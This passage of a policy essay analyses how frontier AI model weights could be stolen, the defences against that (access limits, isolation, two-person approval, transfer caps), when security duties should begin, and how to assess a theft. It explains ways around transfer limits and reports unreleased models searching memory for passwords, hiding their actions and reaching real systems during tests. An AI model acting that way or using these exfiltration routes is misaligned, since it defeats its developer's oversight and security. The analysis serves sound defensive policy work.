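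Anthropic said Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or weights (TechRadar, *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*). It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. This and the OpenAI case suggest that a laboratory's office systems are easier to enter than the systems that hold its models. But an attempt by a start-up over several days shows little about what an intelligence service could do in a year.

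The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run a model. Prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages at the trial, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) puts the total at about 14,000. Neither account mentions model weights. Ding took information about how to build a cluster for training models, and he founded a company in China that proposed to build one. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company claimed experience with Google's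 platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions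 five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could read many of the documents. The jury convicted him, but the verdict doesn't establish how many people had access. An employee stealing weights would probably be easier to notice than one stealing documents, because a thousand documents might take up about a gigabyte, while the weights of a frontier model take up at least a thousand times as much.

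Neither of Anthropic's accidental leaks in March 2026 included model weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that details of Mythos were in a database that anyone could open. The other leak exposed the source code of Claude Code, which is only a harness.

In April, members of a private Discord group used Mythos Preview itself without authorisation. They combined one member's access as an Anthropic contractor with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. They used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic traced the reported access to an outside vendor's systems and had found no sign that its own systems were compromised, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach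 of its Mythos AI model*. The group could query the model, but there is no evidence that it could copy the weights.

A source cited by The Decoder claimed that the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, a contractor's account gave access to models that Anthropic may not have shared even with its chosen partners. One possible reason, according to CBS News, is that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models.

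David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, so a leak was almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have breached it, because if a random online group could get in, China could too. That reasoning is plausible but isn't evidence that China did get in.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and Anthropic's similar incidents, showed that test environments can have outside connections that their owners don't know about. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the environments were online because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026)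 reported that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner.

These connections did not necessarily put the weights at risk. An agent's commands usually run on one machine while its weights are on another, and only text passes between them. But a developer that is wrong about how its test machines are connected could also be wrong about how the servers that hold the weights are connected.

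### Is an unreleased model easier to steal than a public one?

Delaney and colleagues believe that stealing an internal model is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing a public one, which is why their guide covers outside hackers only when they work with insiders. They make this claim in a footnote and don't give reasons for it.

A good argument for their view is that release normally adds copies of a model without removing any. Anyone who could have stolen the model before release could use the same route afterward, or try the new production servers. A thief also has less time to steal an unreleased model, because it may be exposed for only weeks before release.

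The opposing argument is that too many people and programs can reach a model while it is still in research. RAND's 2024 report advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of guarded systems and to reduce the number of people with access, which suggests that some developers had not done both. Delaney and colleagues themselves note that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training systems, security controls and weights, and that outsiders rarely get to examine a model that a company uses only in-house.

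Weak outside scrutiny probably matters less for theft than for other risks, because most outside testing of a public model examines how it behaves and doesn't show how well its developer guards the model files.

Wide research access is a stronger objection to the argument about copies, which assumes that research copies remain as easy to reach after release as before. A developer might delete old checkpoints at launch, move the weights to a more tightly controlled system, or withdraw access from researchers who have started on the next model. The released model could then be harder to steal than it was a month earlier, even though more copies exist.

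The answer may also depend on who the thief is. A hacker with no inside help has more to attack once a model is public, so Delaney and colleagues are probably right about hackers. A researcher who can already copy the weights gains nothing from the new production servers, so theft is about as easy for them before release as after, unless the developer tightens access in between.

A developer could settle much of this by comparing one model a month before release and a month after. It could count the model's copies and the people and agents able to copy its weights, and hire one team of testers to try to reach the weights in both settings with the same time and money. If many more people could copy the model before release, and the testers found the research cluster easier to break into, unreleased models would be the easier target. Records of near misses, such as weights found on a machine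 that should not have held them, would also help.

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report much of this information, including how many people have each level of access and the results of tests in which an insider has help from a foreign intelligence service. But they want regulators to keep it confidential, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide. The public might therefore not learn where unreleased models are exposed, even if regulators do.

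### What the main defences cost researchers

#### Fewer people with access

When fewer people can copy the weights, a thief has fewer people to bribe, threaten or deceive. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or letting a thief take over their account. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 9.5% with 1,000 people (1 − 0.9999^1000) and about 0.5% with 50.

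Other researchers then have to wait for those 50. Someone who suspects a fault in a model can no longer open the weights and has to ask a colleague to run the check. A developer can reduce these delays by letting most staff fine-tune or inspect a model through a controlled service, without giving them the file. Such a service takes time to build and won't support every experiment.

#### Isolated environments

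An isolated environment has no connection to the internet, or only a few that the developer controls, so an intruder in the company's email or sales software can't simply move on to the weights. Isolation makes research less convenient, because researchers can't download a new software package when they need it and their agents can't look up documentation online. Someone also has to check what enters and leaves the environment.

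Isolation also fails if the developer sets it up wrongly, as the July tests showed. Delaney and colleagues argue that a breach should lower confidence in security measures that had looked adequate on paper. Developers can catch setup mistakes by testing an environment from the inside before putting a powerful model there, and again whenever the environment changes.

#### Two-person approval

Under this rule, nobody can copy the weights or change who has access to them without a second person's agreement. In the example above, 50 people with a 1 in 10,000 risk each form 1,225 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of some pair go wrong in the same year is about 1 in 80,000. This estimate is too low because it treats the two failures as independent. One thief might deceive both people with the same story, and a busy colleague might approve a request without reading it.

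Requiring a second person's approval is practical for rare actions, but it causes too many delays when applied to common ones. If a training run fails at night, thousands of chips may stand idle until the approver wakes up. Agents add to the problem because they can produce requests much faster than people can judge them. Developers therefore have to let routine operations go ahead automatically and require approval for only a few, such as moving weights out of the cluster. A thief will then look for a routine operation that can also get the weights out.

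#### Limits on outbound data

Weights are much larger than almost any data that has to leave a secure system, so a developer can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave. Sending one terabyte (a trillion bytes) at 1 MB (a million bytes) per second takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. The table applies the same arithmetic to a model with a trillion parameters.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 100 MB per second |
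|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 6 days | 1.4 hours |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 23 days | 5.6 hours |
| Full checkpoint with optimiser data | 14 TB | 162 days | 39 hours |

A thief who compresses 16-bit weights to 4 bits before sending them needs a quarter of the time. Even with a limit of 1 MB per second, a thief could send 3.6 TB in the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its restricted release. The developer would have to lower the limit to about 0.14 MB per second to make the 4-bit copy take all six weeks. The limit is therefore most useful for gaining time, and the developer still needs monitoring that would notice days of unusual traffic. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the system, or a thief could use several at once. It doesn't stop someone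 from carrying out a disk, so the developer has to encrypt stored copies as well.

This defence suits an unreleased model better than a public one. Text is roughly four bytes per token, so a limit of 1 MB per second allows about 250,000 tokens per second. That might be enough for a few thousand employees, but not for a service with millions of customers. If staff only query an unreleased model, its limit could therefore be much tighter, which also supports Delaney and colleagues' view.

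Transfer limits are harder to apply to research clusters. Teams that train across several sites have to move whole checkpoints between them, and a 14 TB checkpoint would take more than five months at 1 MB per second. These teams need exceptions for large transfers, which a thief might use. Data can also leave by a route that looks internal. Ding uploaded Google's files to an account on Google's own cloud service, so a limit only on traffic leaving the company might not have applied to his uploads.

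#### Protection in hardware

Some defences would let people use the weights without reading them. With confidential computing, the chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area that even the server's owner can't inspect. This is especially useful against a dishonest cloud host. A secure weight module would go further by keeping the weights in purpose-built, tamper-resistant hardware.

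For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the work they thought most important. Confidential computing came fourth and the secure weight module eighth. Permission systems for AI agents came third, and methods for auditing AI companies seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits and tests to AI laboratories and helped Anthropic review its July incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The paper discloses this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias. The conflict gives more reason to doubt the ranking of audits than the rankings of confidential computing and the secure weight module.

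Both kinds of hardware protection suit production better than research. A production server uses the same weights for months and only has to return text. Researchers constantly change the weights and want to inspect the results, so a module that hid the weights from everybody would block some of the work of developing the next model.

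## When should the duty to protect a model's weights begin?

The duty to protect a model's weights should begin before training, as soon as the developer expects the model to be dangerous. Stronger security takes months to build, and a checkpoint can become worth stealing within weeks of the start of training. Most current rules either start the duty later or let the developer decide when it starts.

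### Five possible triggers

A trigger is the event after which a developer must give a model's weights stronger protection. Companies, researchers and lawmakers have used or discussed five triggers: a forecast that the model will be dangerous, the start of a large training run, a test result on a checkpoint, first internal use, and public release.

A forecast can trigger the duty earliest. The developer uses its training plan and the results of earlier models to estimate what the finished model will be able to do. If the estimate includes a dangerous ability, the developer can build the security before any weights exist. But forecasts miss surprises, and the developer has a financial interest in a reassuring answer. Forecasts are also hard to make precisely. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a sixfold safety margin of further scaling between a tested model and a dangerous one. The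 change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a specific number.

The start of a training run above a compute threshold is easier to check. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The run would not pass that threshold until it was 83% complete, so a threshold can trigger the duty early only if it includes the computing a developer plans to use, as California's does.

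Training compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. Trinity Large, an open model with 398 billion parameters, uses only about 13 billion of them for each token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took roughly 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about a 75th of the threshold. A small model with extra training in biology could also stay below the threshold. A threshold also makes developers pay for strong security on every large run, including those that produce models no more dangerous than the ones already on sale.

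Testing checkpoints gives a developer evidence of a model's abilities, including ones nobody forecast. But by the time a test detects a dangerous ability, the weights are already dangerous, and a weak test may miss it. Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason before it answers. Frequent tests are also harder to do well. Anthropic used to run its full set every three months, found that this left too little time, and changed the interval to six months of post-training improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. Most recent models have spent less than six months unreleased.

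When the duty begins also depends on how certain the test result has to be. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for hacking, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. A duty that began at confirmation would have protected Astra's weights for only two days before release.

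Starting the duty at first internal use would give it a clear date, at the point when many more people and agents begin to work with a model. But it would leave out training and any copies that testers hold. A developer could also blur the date by giving a few staff access at a time. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had delayed "full internal deployment" of one model and limited its use while testing continued. It is unclear whether a duty tied to internal use would start with the limited use or the full use.

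A duty that begins at public release costs the least and is the least useful against early theft. Release is a sensible trigger for duties meant to prevent harms that customers cause, since a model has no customers before then. But a duty to protect weights would never begin for a model that is never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

### One model under all five triggers

Suppose a developer forecasts on 4 January 2027 that its next model will be dangerous. It starts the training run on 5 April. On 17 May the checkpoints become dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and on 31 May a test shows this. Staff begin using the model on 12 July, and the company releases it on 20 September.

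The table counts the weeks after 17 May in which the weights have only the weaker protection, assuming that work on stronger security starts on the day of the trigger and that training continues in the meantime.

| Trigger | Date | Security already built | Security takes 6 weeks | Security takes 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4 January | 0 weeks | 0 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Start of the run | 5 April | 0 weeks | 0 weeks | 20 weeks |
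| Test result | 31 May | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 28 weeks |
| First internal use | 12 July | 8 weeks | 14 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Public release | 20 September | 18 weeks | 24 weeks | 44 weeks |

If the developer already has the stronger security and only has to move the model into it, a test result is almost as good a trigger as a forecast. If the security takes 26 weeks to build, only the forecast triggers the duty early enough to give the weights any stronger protection before release, and that protection still arrives seven weeks late. To have it ready on time, the developer would have to make its forecast by mid-November 2026 or start the run seven weeks later.

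A developer that relies on tests can also stop the run when a test shows danger and lock the checkpoints in offline storage. This protects the weights, but the developer then has to find other work for thousands of chips until the security is built. Postponing a run before it starts costs less, because the developer can plan for the delay.

The number of weeks is only a rough measure of risk. A checkpoint from May is worth less to most thieves than the finished model in August, so the later weeks in each row carry more risk than the earlier ones.

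### How long stronger security takes to build

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

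Six weeks is therefore a minimum. Some of the work had started before the delay, and some will continue after it. Anthropic still plans to move more of its research into secure clusters and replace outside suppliers' software with its own. Amodei also wrote that the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Johnson instead describes the same announcement as delaying both a model's release and its use by employees. Both accounts may be partly right, because in the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei mentions separate delays to public launches and to internal deployment. Anthropic therefore seems to have held back different models at different stages.

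Longer projects are common. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes a wide gap in Anthropic's published roadmap between its present security and its goal for roughly a year from now. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an automated system to find ways past its misuse filters, and met it in October, almost three months early. That project did not involve protecting weights, but it suggests that serious safety engineering normally takes seven or eight months. The 26 weeks in the table are a reasonable guess for moving up one RAND level, but reaching SL5 would take much longer.

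### The case for starting before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that the AI industry had wrongly copied its approach to safety from consumer products. Manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, through theft, misuse by staff or its own actions inside the company, and testing it shortly before release is too late to address any of these risks.

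METR argued that a developer can end the risks of public access by taking a model offline, and the risks of internal use by telling staff to stop, but that stopping training doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. It therefore wanted developers to secure their weights before building more powerful models, to forecast abilities before training, and at the very least to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It compared this with the rules for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strong security comes long before any product.

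METR's argument leaves out one remedy, deleting the weights. But few developers would delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so METR is right in practice. Its proposals also depend on forecasts, which are least reliable for the sudden jumps in ability that matter most.

Four months later, in May 2025, Anthropic took nearly the opposite view and narrowed its security standard to exclude insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. It reasoned that a reliable way past a model's refusals was more likely than stolen weights to give many people dangerous help with weapons, and that few employees were capable of theft. That reasoning is plausible for a model on sale but much weaker for an unreleased one. Outsiders can't prompt an unreleased model, so theft or a leak is their main route to it.

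### Stronger security for the riskiest internal models

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposed a compromise in 2026 called "differential security". Companies would identify the internal models that pose more risk than their leading public model, and secure those to a higher standard by default. They would not have to raise their security everywhere at once.

The standard would be strong enough to stop RAND's OC4 attackers, so it would be roughly SL4. To decide which models need it, a company would run the automatic check of its inventory and then assess the doubtful cases in depth. The assessment would cover a model's abilities, its access to company systems, what a thief could do with it, and how it differs from the version it came from. It would also consider what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards or gave it better tools.

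That last question would cover many models, because a thief can usually remove a model's refusals cheaply. A company that judged models by what a thief could make of them would find fewer differences between variants than one that judged them by their current behavior. The proposal would matter most for models more capable than anything the company sells, and for versions with added dangerous skills.

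This approach is practical because a company could try its strictest controls on a few models, learn how they burden staff, and then extend them. The essay suggests surveying employees first, since controls that make research unbearable will not last. The weakness is that if the company checks a model only when it enters the inventory as a finished version, the model's checkpoints will already have spent weeks under the ordinary standard.

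### What the companies promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the clearest trigger based on forecasts. Models that have reached Critical capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, need extra safety and security controls during development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". The essay that proposed differential security quotes this clause as a rare exception among company policies, but also criticises it. OpenAI gives few details of the controls or when they must be in place. The clause also doesn't cover an unreleased model that is more dangerous than any model on sale but falls short of Critical.

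The framework's wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its protections by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse once outsiders have access.

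Anthropic's rule was firmer in October 2024, when its policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3, which replaced that policy in February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text recommends that the industry protect weights from theft at any stage, with security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for models that could replace rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone. It plans to maintain its existing protections and, for models that could automate research, to fund ambitious security projects.

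Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has such a model or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A company rarely has such evidence about its rivals, so Anthropic may never have to delay under either commitment.

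*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about limits than to retain commitments the company would not follow. It also warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has since postponed pre-training for security reasons, although nothing in the policy appears to have required it to. In August 2026 it also published a risk report that covers the unreleased Model 2 and describes how the company reviews models before internal deployment.

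Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties security to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. It recommends security of around SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The recommended security depends on what a model can do rather than on whether it is public. Version 3.0, which Delaney and colleagues cited in April 2026, also describes measures for "high-stakes internal deployments", but these address the risk of a model undermining human control rather than the risk of theft.

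### The dispute over Mythos Preview

A disagreement about Anthropic's policy shows why the wording of a trigger matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff first used Claude Mythos Preview. One clause required Anthropic to publish a discussion of an internal model's risks within 30 days of determining that the model posed significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

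The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* examines whether this broke the rule. The 30 days ran from when Anthropic determined that the extra risk was significant, not from first use, and the policy set no deadline for making that determination. Anthropic therefore complied if it made the determination on 9 March or later, or never made it.

The case for a breach rests on Anthropic's statements that Mythos Preview had "the potential to significantly affect" its earlier risk assessment and that the risk was higher than for previous models. But Anthropic also called that risk "very low", and a very low risk may not be significant even if it has grown. The post concludes that the question is too ambiguous to settle. Only the date of the determination could settle it, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one.

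The author thought a second charge was stronger. Anthropic also had to publish a discussion when it "publicly" deployed a much more capable model. It treated the announcement on 7 April as such a deployment, although only selected organisations got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the author saw no principled reason not to count the earlier access. A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public, which Mythos Preview never had, and that the reference to the rule might be left over from an earlier plan or document. Another commenter answered that Anthropic should not be able to rely on ambiguities in its own promises.

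Anthropic has since revised the clause, which now applies only if a model's risks "significantly exceed" those of every model the company has publicly analysed. The 30 days still start when the company makes its determination, which has no deadline. The clause concerns publication rather than security, but a duty to protect weights would have the same weakness if it began only when a developer "determined" that a model was dangerous. A rule could avoid this by requiring the determination before a run starts or before staff get access.

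### What the law requires

Company frameworks are voluntary unless a law makes them enforceable. Four legal texts bear on unreleased models.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | When protection of weights must begin | Minimum level of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market | Unclear for the time before a model reaches the market | "Adequate" |
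| EU Code of Practice | Companies that have signed it | During development, rising with the model's abilities | A list of controls, or equivalents |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train | Whenever the developer's own framework says | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same developers | Whenever the developer's own framework says | None |

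The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk. But its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a narrow reading, a developer has no duty under the Act to protect a model's weights until the model is on the market. On a broader reading, the duties of a developer who puts a model on the market cover the model's whole life, so the developer needs to have protected the weights from the start. A model that never leaves the company could fall outside the Act on either reading. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act isn't explicit about whether it covers internal use.

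The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists more specific measures for "unreleased model parameters". Signatories must keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, prevent copying to devices they don't manage, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and control physical access to the machines. These duties last until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so "unreleased" includes models that are on sale but whose weights are unpublished. Another part of the Code requires protection against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out.

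The Code comes closest to a legal minimum. Each signatory chooses which attackers its security should stop, but these must include outside criminals and insiders, which resembles SL3. They don't have to include states. Signatories can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same aim, and can phase in controls as a model becomes more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

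California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer must also review its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. New York's text is nearly the same. As Delaney and colleagues point out, neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework. A company could comply by writing that stronger protection begins on release day and then keeping to that.

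The value of such a law therefore depends on which promises a company puts in the document that legally binds it. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate framework is weaker than this policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break the policy's promises about internal models without breaking California law.

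Both leading companies have asked for stricter rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Amodei's proposal would apply earlier. According to Mathur, he wants companies to assess security risks before they begin training or internal deployment, and he wants regulators to be able to block either.

### Objections to an early duty

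Strong security slows research, and an early duty slows it for longer. In the imagined case, the developer works under the stricter rules for 24 weeks before release if the duty begins at the start of the training run, and for ten weeks if it begins at first internal use. Few companies publish the overhead of such measures. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, though it is meant to watch what models do, not to guard their weights.

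Delaying a release to protect the weights also shrinks the developer's lead. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. By the earlier calculation, stealing a model six weeks (1.5 months) before release saves a rival about 4.5 months if the rival would otherwise catch up four months after release and needs one month to get the stolen weights running (1.5 + 4 − 1). A six-week delay gives every rival about 1.5 months. Judged only by the developer's lead, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by about 33 percentage points, for example from 40% to 7%. That is a large reduction for six weeks' work, but the same security will also protect later models. If it protects three models, a reduction of 11 percentage points for each would be enough,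 even without counting any harm a thief might do with them.

If a developer builds stronger security for a model that turns out to be harmless, it has spent the money early but seldom wasted it, because the next model or the one after will probably need the same security. The risk of a false alarm is a stronger objection to controls that hinder daily work, such as slow approvals or isolated networks. A developer can limit that burden by building the secure cluster based on a forecast, training the model inside it, and relaxing the daily rules if tests on the checkpoints find nothing dangerous.

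The hardest problem is that the duty would burden some developers more than others. A company that postpones a training run while others continue falls behind. Anthropic gave this as its reason for abandoning unconditional commitments, arguing that if careful developers stop, the ones with the weakest protection set the pace. A law that covers every large developer removes much of this problem within one country, but not between countries. Smaller companies have a different problem because a secure cluster costs about the same whether a firm trains one model in it or ten. California spares them by applying its framework rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a dangerous model is just as useful to a thief if a small company trained it, so a revenue-based exemption can leave weights least protected at the companies that already struggle to afford security.

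## How can anyone judge the damage when the stolen model has not been tested?

A developer whose untested model is stolen normally still has its own copy, so it can start testing as soon as it discovers the theft. The tests give a range of capabilities, from what the model has done in a test to what it could plausibly do with better tools and more training. The developer needs intelligence agencies to find out who has the model and what they plan to do with it.

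### The questions to ask, in order

An assessment goes fastest in the order below, because each answer narrows the next question. For example, if only part of the model file was stolen, assessors don't need to consider what chips the thief has.

| Question | What the developer can find out alone | What needs intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What did the thief copy, and is it complete? | Which files the intruder reached and roughly how much data left | Whether a full copy exists elsewhere, if the logs are missing |
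| Who has it? | The account and route the thief used | Who was behind the theft, and whether they passed copies on |
| Can they run it? | How many chips the model needs, and whether the software to run it was also stolen | Whether the thief has those chips and the engineers |
| What can it do? | Most of the answer, by testing the retained copy | Classified tests, for example of help with nuclear weapons |
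| How soon could harm follow? | The shortest plausible time | The thief's plans and preparations |

Traffic logs can rule out some losses. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and 0.6 TB of data left the company without explanation. The thief can't have taken a full 14 TB checkpoint or even the 2 TB of 16-bit weights by that route, but could have taken a copy compressed to 4 bits.

The developer also has to identify exactly which version was stolen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. If somebody had stolen the early checkpoint, a test of the April version would have overstated the damage. A developer that deletes old checkpoints may have only a later version to test.

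The time until harm is measured from the theft, not from its discovery. If the thief is a strong laboratory that needs two to six weeks to get the weights running, and the company discovers the theft after 40 days, the thief may well be using the model already.

### The 1999 assessment of Chinese nuclear espionage

American intelligence agencies faced similar questions in the 1990s, when they found evidence that China had obtained classified information about US nuclear warheads. A team from several agencies wrote a damage assessment, and a panel of outside experts led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it. The government published the key findings in April 1999.

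The assessors concluded that espionage had given China at least basic design information on several modern warheads, including the W-88, which the US Navy carries on its Trident missiles. They judged that the information had probably sped up China's work on future weapons by helping its designers avoid less promising approaches, much as Fuchs's reports had done for the Soviet Union. They saw no sign that China had yet deployed a new nuclear weapon as a result.

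They could not determine how much China had obtained in total, or whether it had any blueprints. They also could not separate the effects of espionage from the effects of published research, contact with foreign scientists and China's own work. They did not know whether China had passed the secrets to other countries.

A month later, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a more alarming account. It stated that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads and that its design information was now on a par with that of the United States. The committee and the intelligence assessors agreed that China had obtained important secrets, but they differed on what China could do with them. The assessors thought China was more likely to use the information in its own designs than to copy American warheads, and noted that its weapons programme still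 had significant weaknesses. The committee focused more on what China might eventually build, so its account is closer to an upper estimate.

Some of the evidence came from a doubtful source. In 1995 a volunteer gave the CIA a Chinese document containing information about the W-88, and the Cox Committee reported that the CIA later decided he had been acting for Chinese intelligence. A thief may therefore reveal a theft deliberately and choose what the victim learns about it.

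A developer has one advantage over the 1999 assessors in that it can run the stolen model the same day, while they had to infer what the secrets were worth to a foreign weapons programme. But a developer knows far less than an intelligence agency about what a foreign laboratory is doing.

### How to put bounds on unknown abilities

#### Forecasts

A developer can forecast a model's abilities from smaller or earlier models before testing it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the model's loss from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth as much compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but warned that some abilities were still hard to predict.

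This method fails when capabilities jump suddenly. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecast based on that trend would have underestimated the model by the same amount. An upper estimate should therefore allow for a surprise at least as large as the biggest recent one.

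Even after testing, it can be hard to say how large a jump in capability was. Anthropic calculated that its models' progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. The error bars for Mythos Preview were wide because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

#### Quick tests

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February 2026 shows how much testing a developer can do in a day. Staff ran about a dozen light assessments at once. They replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and had security specialists press it to steal weights and cryptographic keys, which it refused to do.

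Anthropic later found that the review had missed the model's most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during weeks of monitored use afterwards. Earlier versions had searched a computer's memory for passwords and, in rare cases, hidden what they had done. Testers had trouble simulating long working sessions, rare behaviour takes many trials to detect, and the short deadline led staff to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot. A developer worried about theft could rehearse its tests in the same way, so that they are ready if a model is stolen.

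Someone assessing a theft should run these tests on a helpful-only version, because refusals can make a model look less able than it is and a thief can usually remove them.

#### Full elicitation

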